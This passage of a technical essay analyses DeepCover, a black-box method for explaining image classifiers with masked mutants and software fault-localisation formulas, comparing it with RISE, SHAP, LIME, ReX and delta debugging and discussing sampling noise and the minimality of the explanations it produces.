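The feedback also affects the counts in ordinary cases. The masks are placed at random, but their size depends on the previous result, and a mutant with fewer masked pixels is more likely to keep the label. For example, a classifier might respond only to the number of visible pixels and keep the label whenever less than half the image is masked. From the second mutant on, σ then alternates between 36.7%, where the label survives, and 53.3%, where it changes. Over 2,000 mutants, a typical pixel is kept in 633 where the label survives and 467 where it changes, and masked in 367 where the label survives and 533 where it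 changes. The label therefore survives in 58% of the mutants that keep the pixel and 41% of those that mask it, although no pixel matters more than any other. This difference is the same for all pixels, so it doesn't favour any of them in a ranking. But a higher survival rate when a pixel is kept is a sign that the pixel matters only if the rate is also higher than for other pixels.

### One yes or no per mutant

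Recording only whether the label survives leaves out the classifier's confidence. Suppose a network labels a photograph "ladybug" with 90% confidence. In one mutant the confidence is 85%. In another it is 30%, with "leaf beetle" at 29%. Both count as survivals. In a third mutant, "leaf beetle" is at 30% and "ladybug" at 29%, so it counts as a change, although the network's response is almost the same as for the second. *RISE*, which averages confidence, would give the second and third mutants nearly equal weight and the first much more.

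In an idealised case where confidence follows a normal distribution and the label changes at the median, a yes-or-no label keeps 2/π, or about 64%, of the information about a small effect. This means 2,000 labels give about as much information as 1,270 confidence readings. The loss is smaller for a network whose confidence is usually close to 0% or 100%, because the exact confidence then adds little to the label.

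Using a yes-or-no label lets the method work when an interface returns only the name of the top class. The label also fits the definition of a sufficient set, which does not specify a confidence level. Chockler and colleagues kept the same label for ReX.

The yes-or-no label also makes balance matter more for DeepCover than for RISE. A label carries one bit of information when both outcomes are equally likely, about 0.47 bits on average when 90% of mutants survive, and none when all survive. *RISE* uses the classifier's confidence, which can change while the label stays the same, so it needs no feedback loop and draws its masks with equal chances of hiding and showing each part.

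### How much of the ranking is chance

Random masking makes some irrelevant pixels look important by luck, and the size of this effect is simple to estimate. Take a pixel with no influence on the label, and assume that each of 2,000 mutants keeps half the image and that half of them survive. The pixel is visible in about 1,000 mutants and masked in about 1,000. The survival rates in the two groups should be equal, but the difference between them has a standard error of

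√(0.5 × 0.5/1,000 + 0.5 × 0.5/1,000) ≈ 0.022.

Differences of two percentage points will therefore be common among pixels that have no effect on the label. With 50,176 pixels, some differences will be much larger. The highest of that many draws from a normal distribution is typically a little over four standard errors above the average, which here means a difference of nearly 10 percentage points. The label might stay the same in 55% of the mutants that keep such a pixel and in 45% of those that mask it, just by chance.

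Whether 0.1 is large depends on how much a single pixel can actually contribute, which is limited. If dᵢ is the true difference in survival rate for pixel i, and the masks hide each pixel independently with probability one half, then pixel i alone accounts for dᵢ²/4 of the variance in the outcome. These contributions can't add up to more than the total variance, which is at most 1/4 for a yes-or-no outcome, so the squares of all the true differences sum to at most 1.

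If 500 pixels, about 1% of the image, share the effect equally, none of them can have a true difference above 1/√500, or about 0.045. That is two standard errors, and less than half the largest difference that an irrelevant pixel reaches by chance. Even if the relevant pixels all reach this maximum, a cutoff at 0.045 would keep only about 250 of them, along with about 1,130 (2.3%) of the 49,676 irrelevant pixels, a ratio of more than four irrelevant pixels to each relevant one.

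In a larger image, each pixel's share is harder to distinguish from sampling error unless m also grows. At 448 by 448 pixels, the same object covers four times as many pixels, so each pixel's maximum share is halved, while the standard error from 2,000 mutants stays the same.

A better formula can't remove this limit, because 2,000 yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2 to the power of 2,000 possibilities, and there are about 2 to the power of 4,036 ways to choose 500 pixels from 50,176. So no procedure could reliably identify an arbitrary set of 500 pixels from a suite of this size. A ranking can do well only if the important pixels form a pattern that the method exploits, such as lying next to each other.

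### Smaller and lopsided suites

Sun and colleagues tested the effect of suite size and balance in 2019, using MobileNet, a compact network, and photographs from ImageNet. They measured quality by the size of the final pixel subset, counting smaller as better. In the first experiment, they compared suites of 200 and 2,000 mutants. The larger suite led to smaller subsets on average, as they expected. The 2020 paper reported that with 200 mutants, explanations were larger by 3% of the image on average, or about 1,500 pixels at 224 by 224. The preprint gives the usual size of an explanation as 10% of the pixels. The smaller suite therefore needs nine-tenths fewer queries, with a noticeable but modest increase in explanation size.

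In the second experiment, Sun and colleagues used unbalanced suites of 2,000 mutants each. One kind of suite had extra mutants that kept the label, and the other had extra mutants that lost it. The explanations were roughly the same average size for both kinds, and they described the method as remarkably robust to balance. The exception was Wong-II, one of the tool's four scoring formulas. It subtracts one raw count from another, whereas the others use ratios, so it is more sensitive to a surplus of either outcome.

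The robustness is awkward for the generation rule, whose main idea is to balance the suite. The 2020 paper still states that the suite should be balanced. The noise calculation reconciles the two. For a single pixel, a tool can compare how often the pixel is visible among survivals and among changes, and if the pixel is visible half the time, the standard error of that difference depends on the split as follows:

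| Surviving and changed labels | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 1,000 and 1,000 | 0.022 |
| 1,500 and 500 | 0.026 |
| 1,800 and 200 | 0.037 |
| 100 and 100 | 0.071 |

A split of three to one increases the noise by only about 15%, which could easily go unnoticed in a comparison of average sizes. Cutting a balanced suite to 200 mutants more than triples the noise. The experimental results are what we would expect if the imbalance was moderate, though the preprint doesn't give the ratios. They aren't evidence that balance is unnecessary, since a suite with only a handful of changed labels would be much noisier. The feedback rule takes little computation and is best understood as a safeguard against extreme cases, so there is little reason to tune it for an exact split.

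The experiment is also limited by its use of subset size, which measures how many pixels must be added, in order of rank, before the label returns. Two rankings could give subsets of the same size while placing quite different pixels at the top.

### Single pixels or blocks

One way to reduce the noise is to mask neighbouring pixels together. *RISE* does this by drawing a random grid of 7 by 7 cells and enlarging it to the size of the image, so that each cell covers about 32 by 32 pixels. *RISE* gives two reasons for not masking each pixel independently. The first is that slight changes in pixel values can cause large swings in a network's confidence, as with adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. The second is that there are so many possible masks that a good estimate would take more samples.

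Masking pixels in blocks makes real effects easier to distinguish from noise. With 2,000 half-masked mutants, the standard error for a block is still 0.022, but because there are only 49 blocks, the largest difference an irrelevant one shows by chance is typically about 0.05 instead of nearly 0.1. Real differences can also be larger. If four blocks share the effect equally, each can have a true difference of up to 0.5, far above the noise. Pixels that contribute too little to detect individually can produce a clear result when a mask hides a thousand of them at once.

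This gain relies on important pixels being next to each other. Chockler, Kroening and Sun (2021) made a similar assumption in *Compositional Explanations for Image Classifiers*. Their method, a forerunner of ReX, first ranks large regions and then subdivides the important ones. They accept that an important pixel could in theory be surrounded by unimportant ones, but report that they did not find this in practice, which they attribute to the continuous nature of images. The assumption is plausible for photographs of objects, but it would be riskier for the scattered, apparently meaningless subsets that Carter and colleagues found, because a block would average each important pixel with its irrelevant neighbours.

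Blocks also make the ranking less precise. If the grid never moved, all 1,024 pixels in a cell would get the same score, and a cell containing the edge of a ladybug would include some of the leaf. RISE shifts each mask by a random distance, so neighbouring pixels do not always share a cell. It also smooths the edges between cells, which leaves many pixels partly dimmed. This works well for an average of confidences, but DeepCover's four counts require each pixel to be either kept or masked, so it would need blocks with hard edges. Even with blocks, RISE sometimes produces noisy maps, which its paper attributes partly to a limited sample of masks, especially when objects vary in size.

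DeepCover's published algorithm masks single pixels, but it is not established whether the released program does too. The 2021 paper by Chockler and colleagues describes both RISE and DeepCover as masking pixels "randomly", even though RISE works with larger cells, so its wording doesn't resolve the question. Code named "DeepCover" may not implement the 2020 method at all, because *You Only Explain Once* also uses the name for ReX, which masks rectangles.

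Some circumstantial evidence suggests that the masks cover blocks of pixels. Sun and colleagues report that their explanations concentrate on one area of the image, such as a raccoon's head, while those from SHAP are spread over the whole picture. By the calculation above, single-pixel masks with 2,000 mutants would leave many irrelevant pixels scattered across the image. The 2020 paper also reports only 3% growth in explanations when 200 mutants are used instead. In the example with 500 relevant pixels, that change would raise the number of irrelevant pixels above the cutoff from 1,130 to about 13,100, an increase equal to 24% of the image. Neither comparison is decisive, because the example is artificial and greedy extraction may stop long before it has collected half the relevant pixels. Anyone who wants to reproduce the results should check the masking code first, since single pixels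 and blocks would give very different rankings from the same number of queries.

### What the queries cost

PROTOZOA, DeepCover's first version, spent nearly all its running time classifying the mutants. Sun and colleagues found that scoring the pixels and extracting the explanation took very little time, less than SHAP needed. They suggested starting with 200 mutants and making a large suite only if the resulting explanation was poor. A user can also try several formulas on the same labelled suite without classifying the mutants again.

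The timing seems inconsistent with the published extraction algorithm, which adds one pixel at a time and runs the classifier after each. An explanation with 10% of the pixels would take about 5,000 queries, more than twice the number needed for the suite. The program probably adds pixels in batches, so the pseudocode can't be relied on for every detail of the implementation.

Under the feedback rule, each value of σ depends on the label of the previous mutant, so a program that follows the rule literally has to classify the mutants one at a time. This is slow, because graphics processors are much faster when they handle many images at once. RISE avoids the problem because it can draw all its masks in advance. DeepCover could also classify mutants in batches by running, say, 20 separate sequences of 100 mutants in parallel, each with its own σ. With the published settings, each sequence would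 still end with nearly equal numbers of both outcomes unless it reached one of the limits.

Other black-box tools also need many queries. *RISE* used 4,000 masks per image for VGG16, an older convolutional network, and 8,000 for ResNet50. ReX divides an image into four rectangles and tests up to 15 combinations of them, which usually fit into one batch, before subdividing further. By default it repeats the process from 20 random starting partitions. Chockler and colleagues prove that the number of calls grows at most in proportion to 2⁴ × n × 20, which is about 16 million for 50,176 pixels. In practice ReX makes far fewer calls, because it refines only the smallest combination that keeps the label and does not divide rectangles of fewer than 10 pixels. On the same server, ReX took about 4 seconds to rank the pixels and RISE took about 10.

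Those times are for a network running on a local graphics processor. A proprietary classifier behind a web interface needs a separate request for each mutant, and each request adds a delay and possibly a fee. At half a second per request, sending 2,000 mutants one at a time takes almost 17 minutes, and sending 200 takes less than two. Closed systems like this are much of the reason for using black-box methods, and for them a small suite may be worth the loss of quality.

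## Scoring pixels with fault-localisation formulas

DeepCover computes each pixel's suspiciousness score from four counts. KS is the number of mutants that keep the pixel and leave the label unchanged, and KC is the number that keep the pixel and change the label. MS and MC are the corresponding numbers for mutants that mask the pixel.

The number of mutants that keep the pixel is K = KS + KC, the number of survivals is S = KS + MS, and the number of changes is C = KC + MC. Every pixel in an image has the same S and C, but K can vary.

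### Six pixels and 64 mutants

A picture with six pixels has only 64 mutants, counting the untouched picture and the blank one, so it is possible to try them all. Suppose the label survives if pixels 2 and 3 are both kept, or if pixel 1 is kept along with at least one of pixels 4, 5 and 6. Half of the mutants keep pixel 1. The label changes in only three of those 32, which mask pixels 4, 5 and 6 and at least one of pixels 2 and 3. Among the 32 mutants that mask pixel 1, the label survives only in the eight that keep both 2 and 3. The other counts follow in the same way:

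| Pixel | KS | KC | MS | MC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 3 | 8 | 24 |
| 2 and 3 (each) | 23 | 9 | 14 | 18 |
| 4, 5 and 6 (each) | 20 | 12 | 17 | 15 |

In total there are 37 survivals and 27 changes.

### The four formulas

PROTOZOA's four formulas come from the software literature. As written here, they replace the failing test with label survival as the event to be explained.

Ochiai = KS / √(S × K)

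The Ochiai formula comes from a 1957 study of where fish species live around Japan. It is the geometric mean of the share of surviving mutants that kept the pixel (KS/S) and the share of mutants keeping the pixel that survived (KS/K). A pixel scores lower if the label often survives when the pixel is masked or often changes when it is kept. Pixel 1 scores 29/√(37 × 32), or 0.84.

Tarantula = (KS/S) / (KS/S + KC/C)

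Tarantula compares how often the pixel appears among survivals with how often it appears among changes. A pixel equally common in both groups scores 0.5. Naish, Lee and Ramamohanarao proved in *A Model for Spectra-based Software Diagnosis* (2011) that sorting by Tarantula gives the same order as sorting by the ratio KS/KC. The formula therefore does not account for how much evidence there is, so a pixel kept in one surviving mutant and no others would get the top score of 1. This is a risk for a rarely executed line of code, but much less of one for a pixel that random masks keep about a thousand times.

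Zoltar = KS / (KS + MS + KC + 10,000 × MS × KC / KS)

Without its last term, Zoltar would be the Jaccard index, the overlap of two sets divided by their union. The last term is a huge penalty that disappears if either MS or KC is zero. One of them may well be zero for a line of code, but both are nonzero for nearly every pixel in an image, so the penalty dominates and the scores are tiny.

Wong-II = KS − KC

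Wong-II subtracts the mutants in which the pixel failed to preserve the label from those in which it was present and the label survived.

| Pixel | Ochiai | Tarantula | Zoltar | Wong-II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.0035 | 26 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.00042 | 14 |
| 4, 5 and 6 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.00020 | 8 |

All four formulas rank the pixels in the same order in this example because each score depends only on KS and rises with it. Every pixel is kept in exactly 32 mutants, and S and C are fixed, so KS determines the other three counts.

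The formulas can disagree only when some pixels are kept more often than others. In a random suite this happens by chance. Take 2,000 mutants that each keep about half the pixels, with 1,000 survivals and 1,000 changes. The number of mutants that keep a given pixel then has a standard deviation of about 22, so one pixel could easily be kept 1,000 times and another 1,040:

| Pixel | KS | KC | MS | MC | Ochiai | Tarantula | Wong-II |
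|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 400 | 400 | 600 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 200 |
| B | 620 | 420 | 380 | 580 | 0.608 | 0.596 | 200 |

Ochiai ranks B first, Tarantula ranks A first, and Wong-II ranks them equally. The formulas therefore differ largely in how they treat pixels that the random masks happened to keep more often.

### The direction of the score

Both published versions of the method assign the roles differently from the formulas above. Sun and colleagues count a changed label as a failing test and a kept pixel as an executed statement, then sort from high to low. Taken literally, these definitions reverse the ranking and put the least influential pixels first. Ochiai becomes KC/√(C × K), which is 0.10 for pixel 1, 0.31 for pixels 2 and 3, and 0.41 for pixels 4 to 6. The other three formulas also reverse the ranking, with Wong-II giving −26, −14 and −8 for the same groups.

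Fault-localisation formulas measure how closely two sets of tests match. In software, the two sets are the tests that executed a statement and the tests that failed, and a close match makes the statement suspicious. With images, the tests are mutants, which are copies of the image with some pixels masked. A pixel that supports the label is usually masked when the label changes, so the mutants that keep it are a poor match for the mutants whose label changes.

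There are two ways to swap the roles so that important pixels get high scores:

1. Treat survival as the failing test and leave "executed" to mean kept. This gives the formulas and scores above.
2. Leave the changed label as the failing test and let "executed" mean masked. Ochiai is then MC/√(C × M), where M is the number of mutants that mask the pixel, and Wong-II is MC − MS.

The second version is closer to debugging, because the lost label is the failure and the pixels whose masking may have caused it are the possible faults. In the six-pixel example, it gives Ochiai scores of 0.82, 0.61 and 0.51 and Wong-II scores of 16, 4 and −2, again in the intended order.

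The two corrections can rank pixels differently on a random suite. With the second, Ochiai ranks pixel A first and Tarantula ranks pixel B first, the reverse of their rankings with the first. Only Wong-II is unaffected, since MC − MS always differs from KS − KC by the same constant, C − S. Naish and Lee studied such swaps in general in *Duals in Spectral Fault Localization*. Exchanging only one of the two roles turns a similarity measure into a dissimilarity measure, which needs a minus sign. Exchanging both gives another similarity measure, and this double exchange relates the two corrections above. A third correction, sorting the printed scores from low to high, can also give a slightly different order.

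The printed definitions don't show which of these the released program uses, but they give little reason to doubt the experiments. Sun and colleagues describe the top-ranked pixels as the most important, and their Tarantula ranking for a photograph of a raccoon starts with the animal's head, which a reversed ranking should have placed late. More likely, the notation doesn't match the code. Users can check by running the program's scoring function on the six-pixel counts. An Ochiai score of 0.84 for pixel 1 indicates the first correction, 0.82 the second, and 0.10 the definitions as printed.

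### Formulas that are optimal for a single bug

Fault localisation has a theory of which formula is best, but it depends on an assumption about bugs. Naish and colleagues assumed a single bug, which every failing test must have executed, and called a formula optimal if no other formula would rank that bug first more often, averaged over all the possible sets of test results for a small model program. They proved that two properties are enough:

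- Any statement that every failing test executed scores higher than any statement that some failing test skipped.
- Among the statements that every failing test executed, the score falls as more passing tests execute them.

One formula with both properties, called Op, scores a pixel as KS − KC/(C + 1). The fraction is always below 1, so it only breaks ties between pixels with the same KS.

Their model program has two if-then-else choices and four statements, one of them buggy. Naish and colleagues also tested the formulas on 137 single-bug versions of real C programs, where they measured how much of the executed code a programmer would have to read before reaching the bug:

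| Formula | Model program, 100 tests: bug ranked first | Real programs: code read before the bug |
|---|---|---|
| Op | 96.8% | 14.4% |
| Zoltar | 96.8% | 14.5% |
| Ochiai | 91.3% | 18.5% |
| Tarantula | 82.2% | 22.5% |
| Wong-II | 75.2% | 42.7% |

Zoltar does well because its penalty is zero for a statement that every failing test executes. On this evidence, a programmer would choose Zoltar from DeepCover's four formulas and avoid Wong-II.

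Nothing in the six-pixel picture corresponds to a single bug, because separate groups of pixels can each produce the label. No pixel has an MS of zero, and even pixel 1 has an MS of 8. Naish and colleagues' simplest optimal formula gives −1 to any statement that a failing test skipped, so it would give −1 to all six pixels and could not rank them. Op still puts the pixels in the usual order, with scores of 28.9, 22.7 and 19.6, but the proof that it is the best choice no longer applies.

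Op could also lose precision on a random suite, since it hardly uses the changed mutants. Suppose the suite is balanced, the masks keep half the pixels, and a pixel has a small effect on the label. Keeping that pixel raises KS and lowers KC by about the same amount, and both counts are equally noisy, so the most informative score gives them equal weight. Wong-II does this, and so does Tarantula for such a pixel. Ochiai and Zoltar give KC about a third of the weight of KS, which loses as much precision as discarding a fifth of the mutants. Op gives KC almost no weight, which loses as much as discarding half.

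Naish and Lee studied deterministic bugs, which cause a failure every time they are executed, and showed that the optimal formulas for them differ from those for single bugs. In a small model with two deterministic bugs and 50 tests, a slightly adjusted Tarantula ranked an average of 0.35% of the statements ahead of the higher-ranked bug, counting ties as half. A formula optimal for single bugs ranked 2.79% ahead of it. In the corresponding single-bug model, the figures were 4.92% for Tarantula and 1.47% for the optimal formula. Naish and Lee concluded that no single formula is best, and conjectured that programmers should use different ones early and late in a project.

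For pixels, the single-bug and deterministic-bug cases correspond to necessity and sufficiency. If a test counts as failing when the label survives masking, a single-bug formula is suited to finding a pixel that the label cannot survive without, and a deterministic-bug formula to finding one that always preserves the label by itself. The second correction discussed earlier, which treats masking as the suspect, swaps the two, so a single-bug formula ranks individually sufficient pixels first. Photographs of ordinary objects rarely have a pixel of either kind, so neither optimality result helps much in choosing a formula.

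A theory of several bugs is a closer comparison, but it offers little help. When Naish and colleagues added more bugs to their models, none of the formulas they examined stayed optimal beyond a very small number of tests, and in some cases Ochiai did better than Op. Landsberg's doctoral thesis, *Methods and Measures for Statistical Fault Localisation* (2016), which Kroening and Chockler supervised, treats multiple faults as a separate problem with its own optimality property and algorithm. Landsberg also found that, for large programs with several faults, directly estimating the probability that each component is faulty worked better than the best ranking formulas.

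Even these results do not quite fit images, because each of several bugs can cause a failure on its own, whereas pixel 2 has no effect unless pixel 3 is also present. The groups are alternatives, but the pixels within a group are needed together, and a score computed from one pixel's counts cannot represent a group.

### How the four scores compared

There is no theory for choosing between the formulas, so the choice has to rest on experiments. In 2019, Sun and colleagues compared the sizes of the explanations that the formulas led to, again with MobileNet and ImageNet photographs. Ochiai, Tarantula and Zoltar gave very similar results, with none consistently best, while Wong-II's results differed. On the raccoon photograph, Tarantula led to the smallest explanation, Ochiai and Zoltar led to somewhat larger ones that resembled each other, and Wong-II ranked more of the background highly than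 the other three.

In a second test they blackened pixels from the top of each ranking until the label changed, up to a limit of 10% of the image. A good ranking should change the label with few pixels. Again no formula was best on every image, and Wong-II did clearly worse than the others once more than 2% of the pixels had to change. For a photograph of a salt shaker, which the network relabelled "thimble", Tarantula's altered image looked closest to the original.

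Sun and colleagues made Tarantula the default because its explanations, judged by eye, seemed the most intuitive for most images. The measured differences between Tarantula, Ochiai and Zoltar are too small to make the choice important. They also note that they tried only four of the hundreds of existing formulas.

Wong-II's poor performance is harder to explain than it first appears. In software, it does poorly because few tests fail, so the passing tests dominate the subtraction in its formula. In the largest set of programs that Naish and colleagues used, only 3.5% of tests failed on average. In their model program, when fewer than 5% of tests failed, Wong-II ranked the bug first 58% of the time and Tarantula 80%. When more than half failed, Wong-II reached 93% and Tarantula 82%. DeepCover's feedback rule keeps the numbers of survivals and changes nearly equal, which should remove most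 of this disadvantage.

The formulas also suggest that Wong-II's ranking should not be much worse than both of the good rankings from Tarantula and Ochiai. If a pixel is unmasked in one more mutant that changes the label, then to return to its old score it must also be unmasked in additional mutants that keep the label. The number needed is KS/KC under Tarantula, exactly one under Wong-II, and KS/(KS + 2KC) under Ochiai. When KS is at least as large as KC, Wong-II's number lies between the other two, so if Tarantula and Ochiai both rank one such pixel above another, Wong-II does too. Nearly all pixels should meet this condition under the published rule, because mutants that keep the label tend to have fewer masked pixels.

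Ties may partly explain Wong-II's poor result. Its scores are whole numbers, and with 2,000 mutants and single-pixel masks, chance alone would spread an image's 50,176 pixels over only about 200 values. The sorting routine then determines the order among hundreds of pixels with the same score, perhaps row by row. The test suites in the experiment may also have been less balanced than the rule implies. Either way, the result is stronger evidence against using Wong-II in this tool than against scoring pixels by subtraction.

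For the overall PROTOZOA results, Sun and colleagues ran all four formulas on each image and took the smallest explanation. This is sensible for a user, since all four explanations are sufficient. But the smallest of four can never be larger than any one of them, so the combined tool was bound to look at least as good as its best formula. If the four sizes for an image varied independently around 10% with a standard deviation of two percentage points, the smallest would average about 7.9%. Real rankings from the same mutants are much more alike, so the gain is probably smaller, but it would exist even if the formulas differed only by chance. The curves for the individual formulas therefore give a fairer comparison with tools that produce only one ranking.

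### What the score estimates

Because the masks are random, the difference between the survival rates with and without a pixel,

KS/K − MS/M,

estimates the pixel's average causal effect: how much keeping it raises the chance that the label survives, averaged over random masks on all the other pixels. In the six-pixel example the effect of pixel 1 is 29/32 − 8/32, or 0.66. It is 0.28 for pixels 2 and 3 and 0.09 for pixels 4 to 6. DeepCover's feedback rule adds the same offset to every pixel's difference on average, and comparing only mutants with equal numbers of masked pixels would remove it.

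The average depends on how much of the image the masks hide. If each pixel in the example has a 90% chance of being kept, the effects are 0.19, 0.09 and 0.002, and pixels 4 to 6 look almost irrelevant. At a 10% chance, they are 0.27, 0.10 and 0.08, and pixels 4 to 6 are nearly as important as 2 and 3. DeepCover's feedback rule mostly uses masking levels near the point where the label changes, so its scores describe a pixel's effect near that point. The point varies from one photograph to another.

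Redundancy can also make a useful pixel's effect almost disappear. Pixel 1 has three possible partners, and each partner matters only when the other two are masked. If pixel 1 had ten possible partners, the effect of each would fall from 0.09 to 0.0007. Each partner would still be just as useful in a minimal explanation, but it would take nearly two million mutants to reduce the standard error to the size of the effect. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are often redundant in this way, which is another reason to mask them in blocks.

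*RISE*, which averages the classifier's confidence over the masks that leave a pixel visible, estimates something very similar. If a yes-or-no label replaces the confidence, the average for a pixel is simply KS/K. Each of the four formulas can be written in terms of it:

| Formula | Relation to the average KS/K |
|---|---|
| Tarantula | Gives exactly the same order |
| Ochiai | Gives the same order as KS/K multiplied by √K, so pixels kept more often rank higher |
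| Wong-II | Equals K × (2 × KS/K − 1) |
| Zoltar | Roughly proportional to KS/KC, the odds of survival when the pixel is kept, multiplied by KS/MS |

The first row follows from the proof by Naish and colleagues, because KS/K and KS/KC always rise and fall together. With its default formula, DeepCover therefore ranks pixels exactly as this yes-or-no version of *RISE* would on the same mutants. The two tools differ in how they make the masks, whether they use the classifier's confidence, and DeepCover's last step of extracting a subset. *RISE* as published divides by the number of masks expected to show a pixel instead of the number that did. With yes-or-no labels, it would therefore rank by KS alone, and chance differences in how often pixels are kept would add noise.

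Shapley values, the basis of SHAP, average over different amounts of masking. Pixels are revealed one at a time in random order, and a pixel is credited if revealing it brings the label back and debited if revealing it removes the label. A pixel's Shapley value is its average credit over all orders, which equals the mean of its average effects at every keeping probability from 0 to 1. For the six-pixel picture the values are 0.43, 0.18 and 0.07, and over all six pixels they add up to 1 because the label is present in the full picture and absent in the blank one. Computing exact values for a real image requires too many combinations, and Sun and colleagues point out that SHAP's approximations introduce inaccuracies.

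LIME's simple model is linear, so every visible region adds a fixed amount to the prediction. It normally works with regions larger than a pixel and gives more weight to mutants that resemble the original. If all 64 mutants of the six-pixel picture count equally, the fitted amounts are exactly the average effects, 0.66, 0.28 and 0.09, with a constant of −0.17. The fitted model mispredicts some combinations of pixels. It predicts 0.77 for pixels 1 and 2 together, although they are not sufficient for the label, and 0.39 for pixels 2 and 3, which are. More mutants would not help, because the fit already uses every possible one. Pixels 1 and 2 have high average effects because of how they combine with pixels outside this pair, and adding up single-pixel scores cannot take that into account.

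## Building the subset, and how close it comes to minimal

DeepCover's scores put the pixels in order. Greedy extraction then turns that order into an explanation:

1. Start with an empty set.
2. Add the highest-ranked pixel that is not yet in the set.
3. Mask every pixel outside the set and run the classifier.
4. If the original label has returned, output the set. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

The output is always sufficient, because step 4 checks the property that defines a sufficient set. The loop must end, because once the set holds every pixel, nothing is masked and the classifier receives the original image. Both facts hold for any pixel order, even a random one. The ranking affects only which pixels end up in the set and how many there are.

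An image of n pixels takes up to n queries this way. Bisection would need far fewer, testing the top half of the ranking, then the top quarter or three quarters depending on the result, and so on. For 50,176 pixels, it would take about 16 queries to find a point where adding one more pixel restores the label. This may not be the first such point, since the label can come and go as pixels are added, but the set that includes that pixel is still sufficient.

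### A redundant pixel in first place

In the six-pixel picture used to compare the scoring formulas, the label survives if pixels 2 and 3 are both visible, or if pixel 1 is visible along with at least one of pixels 4, 5 and 6. All four formulas rank pixel 1 first, with 2 and 3 tied behind it. Greedy extraction then runs as follows:

| Visible pixels | Label |
|---|---|
| 1 | changes |
| 1, 2 | changes |
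| 1, 2, 3 | survives |

The procedure outputs {1, 2, 3}, although {2, 3} is sufficient, so pixel 1 is redundant. Pixel 1 has the highest score because of its combinations with pixels 4, 5 and 6, but the procedure stops before adding any of them.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen. A pixel added early may no longer be necessary once the label returns, so they say that the set is minimal only with respect to the order of addition. That is the weakest of four properties that people might have in mind when they call an explanation minimal:

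| Property | Requirement | {2, 3} | {1, 2, 3} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | No sufficient set for the image has fewer pixels | yes | no |
| Subset-minimal | No proper subset is sufficient | yes | no |
| No single pixel removable | Masking any one pixel of the set changes the label | yes | no |
| Minimal in order of addition | The set was insufficient at every earlier step | yes | yes |

In this picture, the first three properties hold for the same four sets: {2, 3}, {1, 4}, {1, 5} and {1, 6}. Small changes to the classifier can make the properties hold for different sets. For example, if pixel 1 needed two of pixels 4, 5 and 6 instead of one, {1, 4, 5} would be subset-minimal but not minimum, because {2, 3} is smaller.

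We can add an exception to the original rules so that the label disappears whenever exactly one of pixels 4 and 5 is visible. The set {2, 3, 4, 5} is sufficient, and no single pixel can be removed, because masking 4 or 5 triggers the exception and masking 2 or 3 breaks the pair that supports the label. But masking 4 and 5 together leaves {2, 3}, which is also sufficient, so {2, 3, 4, 5} is not subset-minimal.

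### Dropping pixels one at a time

A clean-up pass after greedy extraction can remove unneeded pixels such as pixel 1. The program masks each pixel of the set in turn. If the label stays the same, the pixel stays masked for the rest of the pass; otherwise, the program restores it. On {1, 2, 3}, masking pixel 1 keeps the label, but also masking pixel 2 or 3 changes it, so the pass ends with {2, 3}. The published algorithms for DeepCover and ReX do not include this step.

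One pass is enough to make the set subset-minimal if adding pixels to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient. Suppose the pass kept pixel p because the set at that point was insufficient without it. Later steps only removed pixels, so the final set without p is a subset of that insufficient set and is also insufficient. Every proper subset of the final set lacks at least one pixel that the pass kept, so none of them is sufficient.

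Several papers rely on this assumption. *MiSS* (2026), which explains classifiers of three-dimensional point clouds, states it explicitly, and Shitole and colleagues call it reasonable for images. *OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026) proves that dropping features one at a time gives a subset-minimal result when the chosen features must guarantee the label whatever values the others take. The assumption always holds in that setting, because fixing more features leaves fewer ways to change the label. It fails for ordinary image classifiers with a fixed mask. In Kelly and Chockler's example, adding a few pixels changed the classifier's label from ladybug to newt.

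Without the assumption, a single pass may even leave a pixel that could be removed on its own. Suppose a classifier adds up one number per visible pixel and outputs "cat" if the total is above zero. Three pixels contribute +1, +3 and −3.5, for a total of 0.5, so the label is "cat". Masking the first gives −0.5 and masking the second gives −2.5, so the pass keeps both. Masking the third gives 4, so the pass removes it. The +1 pixel is now redundant, but the pass has already checked it. Repeating the pass until it removes nothing fixes this, but doesn't help with {2, 3, 4, 5} in the previous example, where the first pass already removes nothing.

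### The same problem in debugging

Programmers shrink failing inputs in much the same way. *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* (Zeller and Hildebrandt, 2002) presents delta debugging, an algorithm that removes parts of an input while the program still fails. The analogous procedure for an image removes pixels while the classifier still gives the same label. Zeller's *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, a draft of the same work, reports that the algorithm cut 95 user actions that crashed the Mozilla web browser to three, and an 896-line web page to the one line that caused the failure.

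Zeller aimed only for 1-minimality, which means that no single element is removable, because stronger targets can take far more tests. Finding a minimum by testing alone can require testing every subset of the input. Confirming that a set of k elements is subset-minimal takes 2ᵏ − 2 tests, while confirming 1-minimality takes only k. For an explanation of 5,000 pixels, confirming 1-minimality takes 5,000 queries, while the number needed to confirm subset-minimality has about 1,500 digits.

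Delta debugging splits the input into halves and tests each one. If a half still produces the failure, the algorithm continues with that half. If neither does, it splits the input more finely and tests each piece, as well as everything except that piece. It stops when removing any single element makes the failure disappear. On the six-pixel picture, it could find that {1, 2, 3} is sufficient, then that {1} is not but {2, 3} is, and finally that neither {2} nor {3} is sufficient. It would reach {2, 3} in five queries without ranking the pixels, although a different first split could lead to {1, 5}.

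Researchers first applied the method to neural networks that process source code. *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization* (2020) and *Understanding Neural Code Intelligence Through Program Simplification* (2021) both used it to shorten programs while keeping a model's prediction the same. Images have far more parts than programs. *DD-CAM* (Khadka, Kacker and colleagues, 2026) gives the number of queries for M parts as between the order of M log M and M², or roughly 780,000 to 2.5 billion for 50,176 pixels.

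Khadka and colleagues therefore apply delta debugging to larger units inside the network. In a convolutional network, these are feature maps, the grids of activity that the last convolutional layer produces. In a vision transformer, they are typically 196 patch tokens. This requires access to the network's internals, which a black-box user doesn't have. For networks whose last layer simply adds up the units' contributions, they use a shortcut that tests each unit once, and they claim the same 1-minimality. Contributions of +1, +3 and −3.5 are a counterexample. The shortcut is safe if no unit counts against the label, but in real networks some usually do.

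### How hard exact minimality is

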